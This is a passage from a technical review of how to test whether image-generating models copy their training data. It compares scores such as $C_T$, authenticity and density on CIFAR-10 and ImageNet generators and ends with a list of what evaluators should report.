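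They report that their index varies 6 to 20 times less than $C_T$ across alterations, but this ratio compares the standard deviations of two scores with different units, so it is not very informative. Their results for single scans are more useful. The index separated copies from new scans perfectly when the copies were exact, noisy or brighter (an AUC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.76 for copies rotated by up to 5 degrees and about 0.73 for mirrored copies. Reporting only the AUC of 1.0 would badly mislead a hospital whose generator mirrors its training scans.

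For the three-sample test, one can estimate the smallest detectable share in advance. Suppose that a share $c$ of the samples are exact copies and that the rest lie as far from the training set as fresh data do. With $m$ samples and $n$ held-out examples, a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time has an 80% chance of detecting the copies when

$$c\approx 1.44\,\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n}$$

With 100 generated samples and 100 test samples, the smallest detectable share of copies is 20%. With 1,000 of each it is 6.4%, and with 10,000 of each, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, it is 2%. Generating more samples, however many, would lower it only to 1.4%. The smallest detectable share is usually larger for real generators, because flawed samples offset the copies. The evaluator should therefore plant copies among the generator's own samples too.

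### Noise and missing classes

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, ran the noise and missing-class checks on CIFAR-10. They split the images into a real set and a stand-in for generated samples, then replaced more and more of the stand-ins with noise images. Most fidelity scores fell in proportion to the share of noise, as they should, but the only coverage score that did so was the one they had designed. They also gradually replaced nine classes with images from the tenth. Every image was still real, so the fidelity scores should not have changed, but two fell, including symmetric precision.

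Noise can also raise a score. *Density* counts how many of the balls around real images each generated image falls into, and values near 1 are normal for real data. Of the 13 CIFAR-10 generators that Salvy and colleagues scored, a flow called RESFLOW had the highest density, 2.47. Yet in Stein and colleagues' trials with this model, people had misjudged only 9% of the images, the lowest figure for any CIFAR-10 generator. Salvy and colleagues traced the score to four odd photographs, among them a ship on an almost uniformly grey background. These four lie so far from other images that their balls are very large, and each ball contained more than 10,000 of RESFLOW's samples. About 48,000 of the 50,000 real images had no samples in their balls. Limiting every ball to the median size cut RESFLOW's density to 0.00.

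Vashist and colleagues checked distortion instead. They took 5,000 web photographs and added noise to a compressed version of each until the decoded pictures were visibly damaged. Precision and recall both stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. The check is somewhat unfair as a test of precision, because each picture's original was in the reference set, so the picture started out at the centre of a ball. But the same is true of a generator that makes bad copies of its training images, and it would also get a precision of 1.00.

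### Swapping the training set

A copying score should depend on which images the model trained on. On the circle, the swap replaces the training points 0, 10, ..., 90 with 5, 15, ..., 95, which no generator has seen. The table gives the expected three-sample $z$ (for 100 samples and 100 held-out points) and the authenticity, before and after the swap.

| Generator | $z$, training set | $z$, unseen set | Authenticity, training set | Authenticity, unseen set |
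|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sampler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | −12.2 | +12.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copier | −11.0 | +11.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-coverage sampler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise generator | +12.2 | +12.2 | 1 | 1 |

The three-sample score changes only for the two copiers. The change is so large because the unseen points lie exactly midway between the old ones. With a random unseen set, the copier would score near 0. Authenticity does not change for any generator, so on the circle it gives no information about copying.

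Stein and colleagues ran this check on 13 CIFAR-10 generators. They first searched 100,000 samples from each for near pixel-level copies, and found clear ones from most models. They then computed authenticity and $C_T$ twice, first with the training set and then with test images in its place. Because $C_T$ already uses the test set, they split the test set in two for that score. The results with unseen images closely followed those with training images, so both scores were mostly measuring something other than copying. They also studied the share of overfitted Gaussians, a score from an early version of the feature likelihood divergence. They could not run the swap on this score because, they say, it does not use the training set. It did not track the number of copies either.

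To find out what the scores measured, they drew 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from a mixture of five Gaussians in the plane and scored several artificial generators.

| Artificial generator | Authenticity | $C_T$ | Overfitted Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws from the true distribution | 41% | −0.2 | 60% |
| Only the five cluster centres | 20% | −16.1 | 60% |
| Random training points | 0% | −25.3 | 90% |
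| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 47% | +7.2 | 59% |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 77% | +18.4 | 55% |

$C_T$ strongly signals copying for the generator that outputs only cluster centres, although that generator copies nothing. Its samples lie where the training points are densest, so they are closer to training points than an average test point is. Authenticity depends mainly on how far the samples are from the data. A perfect generator scores 41%, close to the 38% expected for randomly scattered points in a plane and well below the 50% that Stein and colleagues treat as the sign of copying.

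They suggest reversing $C_T$, so that it compares how far training points and test points are from their nearest *sample*. The cluster-centre generator then scores −0.9, and the copier −16.7. On the CIFAR-10 models, the reversed score was better than the original but still did not correlate well with the number of copies.

The result on CIFAR-10 may also have arisen because only a small share of the model's samples were copies, in which case even a sound test's score would hardly change when the training set is swapped. Stein and colleagues had found that $C_T$ and authenticity both fell as a VAE reconstructed 30,000 training faces more and more closely, but every sample in that experiment was a reconstruction. The swap is most informative on a set with a known share of planted copies, since a score that still does not change has then clearly failed. Stein and colleagues recommend searching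 for copies directly with a calibrated pixel distance, though this takes tuning and a lot of manual work.

### Thirty criteria for twelve scores

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar collected the known failures of fidelity and diversity scores and turned them into automatic checks. They tested six pairs of scores on artificial data, mostly with 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points, and averaged the results over ten repeats. In one check, the real data follow a standard Gaussian and the synthetic data follow the same Gaussian with a shifted mean. As the mean moves from far left to far right, the two distributions go from almost disjoint to identical and back.

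A score meets the "purpose" criterion if its curve has a clear peak, at least 0.2 above both ends. It meets the stricter "bounds" criterion if it is within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and within 0.05 of 1 at the peak. It has to do this in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Other checks add an outlier, drop or invent clusters, rescale one variable, or change the number of points. There are 30 criteria in all. For some diversity checks, a very wide synthetic distribution could reasonably get a high or a low score, and either counts as a pass in the table if the score is consistent.

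| Pair of scores | Criteria met by the fidelity score | Criteria met by the diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

All twelve scores detected the shifted Gaussian in the looser sense, but none reliably detected that one variable out of many was completely wrong, or that whole numbers had replaced continuous values. Räisä and colleagues conclude that a user can't tell from any of the scores whether a model is good, as opposed to better than another.

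They answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that only artificial data have a known right answer, and that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or flawed. They reply that every score fails so many checks that it would still be inadequate if a few were removed. The third is that an imperfect score can be useful. They agree, provided its users know where it fails.

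The second reply has held up so far. Salvy and colleagues reran the checks with the original code and got a different verdict in seven of 360 cases, because the random seeds change with every session. They also dispute some criteria. Their coverage score failed one because it gave identical distributions 0.947 instead of the required 0.95, and another because it fell when the generator produced extra clusters. With a fixed number of points, extra clusters leave fewer points for the real ones, so a fall is arguably correct. These complaints are fair but affect only a handful of results. Their fidelity score meets 19 of the original criteria, and their coverage score meets 14.

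The first reply holds only for scores that fail the artificial checks. Density met more criteria than any other score in the original study, but it also ranked RESFLOW's pictures first. A score that passes the artificial checks therefore still needs to be checked on real data.

### One model, three verdicts

Jiralerspong and colleagues scored DiT-XL/2 against five other ImageNet generators with three measures of copying, and the verdicts look incompatible.

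| Measure | DiT-XL/2, DINOv2 features | Other five models, DINOv2 features | DiT-XL/2, Inception features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_T$ | +22.6 | +33.6 to +125.5 | −10.8 |
| Authenticity | 65.8% | 69.2% to 86.1% | 66.0% |
| Train-test gap in feature likelihood | −0.99 | −0.74 to −0.40 | −1.94 |

With DINOv2 features, the positive $C_T$ means that the samples lie farther from the training images than validation images do. Yet authenticity is the lowest in the table, and the gap is the strongest sign of overfitting. DiT-XL/2 ranks closest to its training data on all three measures, but each measure has a different threshold between normal and suspicious values.

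$C_T$ depends on the bulk of the samples, so a few copies barely change it. If Jiralerspong and colleagues compared 10,000 samples with all 50,000 validation images at once, a score of 22.6 means that a sample lies farther from the training set than a validation image does 57% of the time. This slight difference is probably due to small flaws in the pictures. If 0.5% of the samples were exact copies of training images, the score would change by less than 1.

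A small minority of training images can produce the gap in feature likelihood. In 1,024 dimensions, a gap of −0.99 means that the log-likelihood of training images is on average about 10 nats higher than that of validation images. Halving the distance between a training image and its closest sample, and narrowing that sample's Gaussian to match, raises the image's log-likelihood by about 710 nats. If one training image in 70 had such a sample, that would account for the whole gap. Differences between ImageNet's training and validation images could also account for much of it, and all six models have a negative gap.

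Authenticity scores are judged against the wrong reference point. A perfect generator would score below 65.8% on scattered data, so a score of 65.8% is not necessarily worse than 86%. DiT-XL/2 may have the lowest score simply because it makes the most realistic images. Its samplers also use *guidance*, which strengthens the influence of the class label and favours typical pictures. The cluster-centre generator showed that typical samples lower authenticity even without copying.

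So a model whose samples are mostly new and slightly flawed, with a few very close to training images, would produce all three results. Stein and colleagues' direct search for copies is consistent with this. They found no pixel-level copies from DiT-XL/2, and fewer than 0.5% of its images closely reproduced the content of a training image. These were mostly in classes whose photographs all look alike, where a close match is weak evidence of copying. I think large-scale copying is unlikely, but the published results do not rule out a small amount.

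The Inception column should not settle the matter, because Inception's own training on ImageNet may push $C_T$ down for every model.

A further test that needs little compute is to remove 10,000 images from the training set and score them as if DiT-XL/2 had generated them. These images are real and, apart from duplicates, are not copies of the remaining ones. If their gap is also close to −1, the model's gap is not evidence of copying. If it is close to 0, the model's gap needs another explanation. A more conclusive test is to retrain the model on a random half of the training images and check whether its samples are systematically closer to that half than to the other. This takes a full training run, and a model trained on half the data may copy more than the original does.

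### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about copying only if the evaluator states:

- **Splits.** The sizes of the training, validation and test sets, whether they come from one random split, and how the evaluator removed duplicates.
- **Features.** The network, the data it learned from, and the result with at least one other network. For DiT-XL/2, the change from DINOv2 to Inception reversed the sign of $C_T$.
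- **Sample counts and settings.** The number of generated and held-out examples in each comparison, and the guidance or temperature.
- **Thresholds.** *SolidMark* (2025) recommends counting copies at several similarity thresholds, because a single threshold or percentile can hide a small group of very close matches.
- **Baselines.** The score of real data in the place of samples, with its spread, and the score after the swap.
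- **The smallest detectable share.** The share of planted copies that the test finds 80% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate, given separately for exact and altered copies.

Evaluators should also say which kinds of copies their test could miss. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) does this for a generator of handwritten digits. It compares distances among generated, training and test digits with distances between sets of real digits, and finds no sign of copying. It then warns that this comparison could miss rare copies that lie equally close to the test set in Inception's feature space. It also searches for pixel-level duplicates and finds none.
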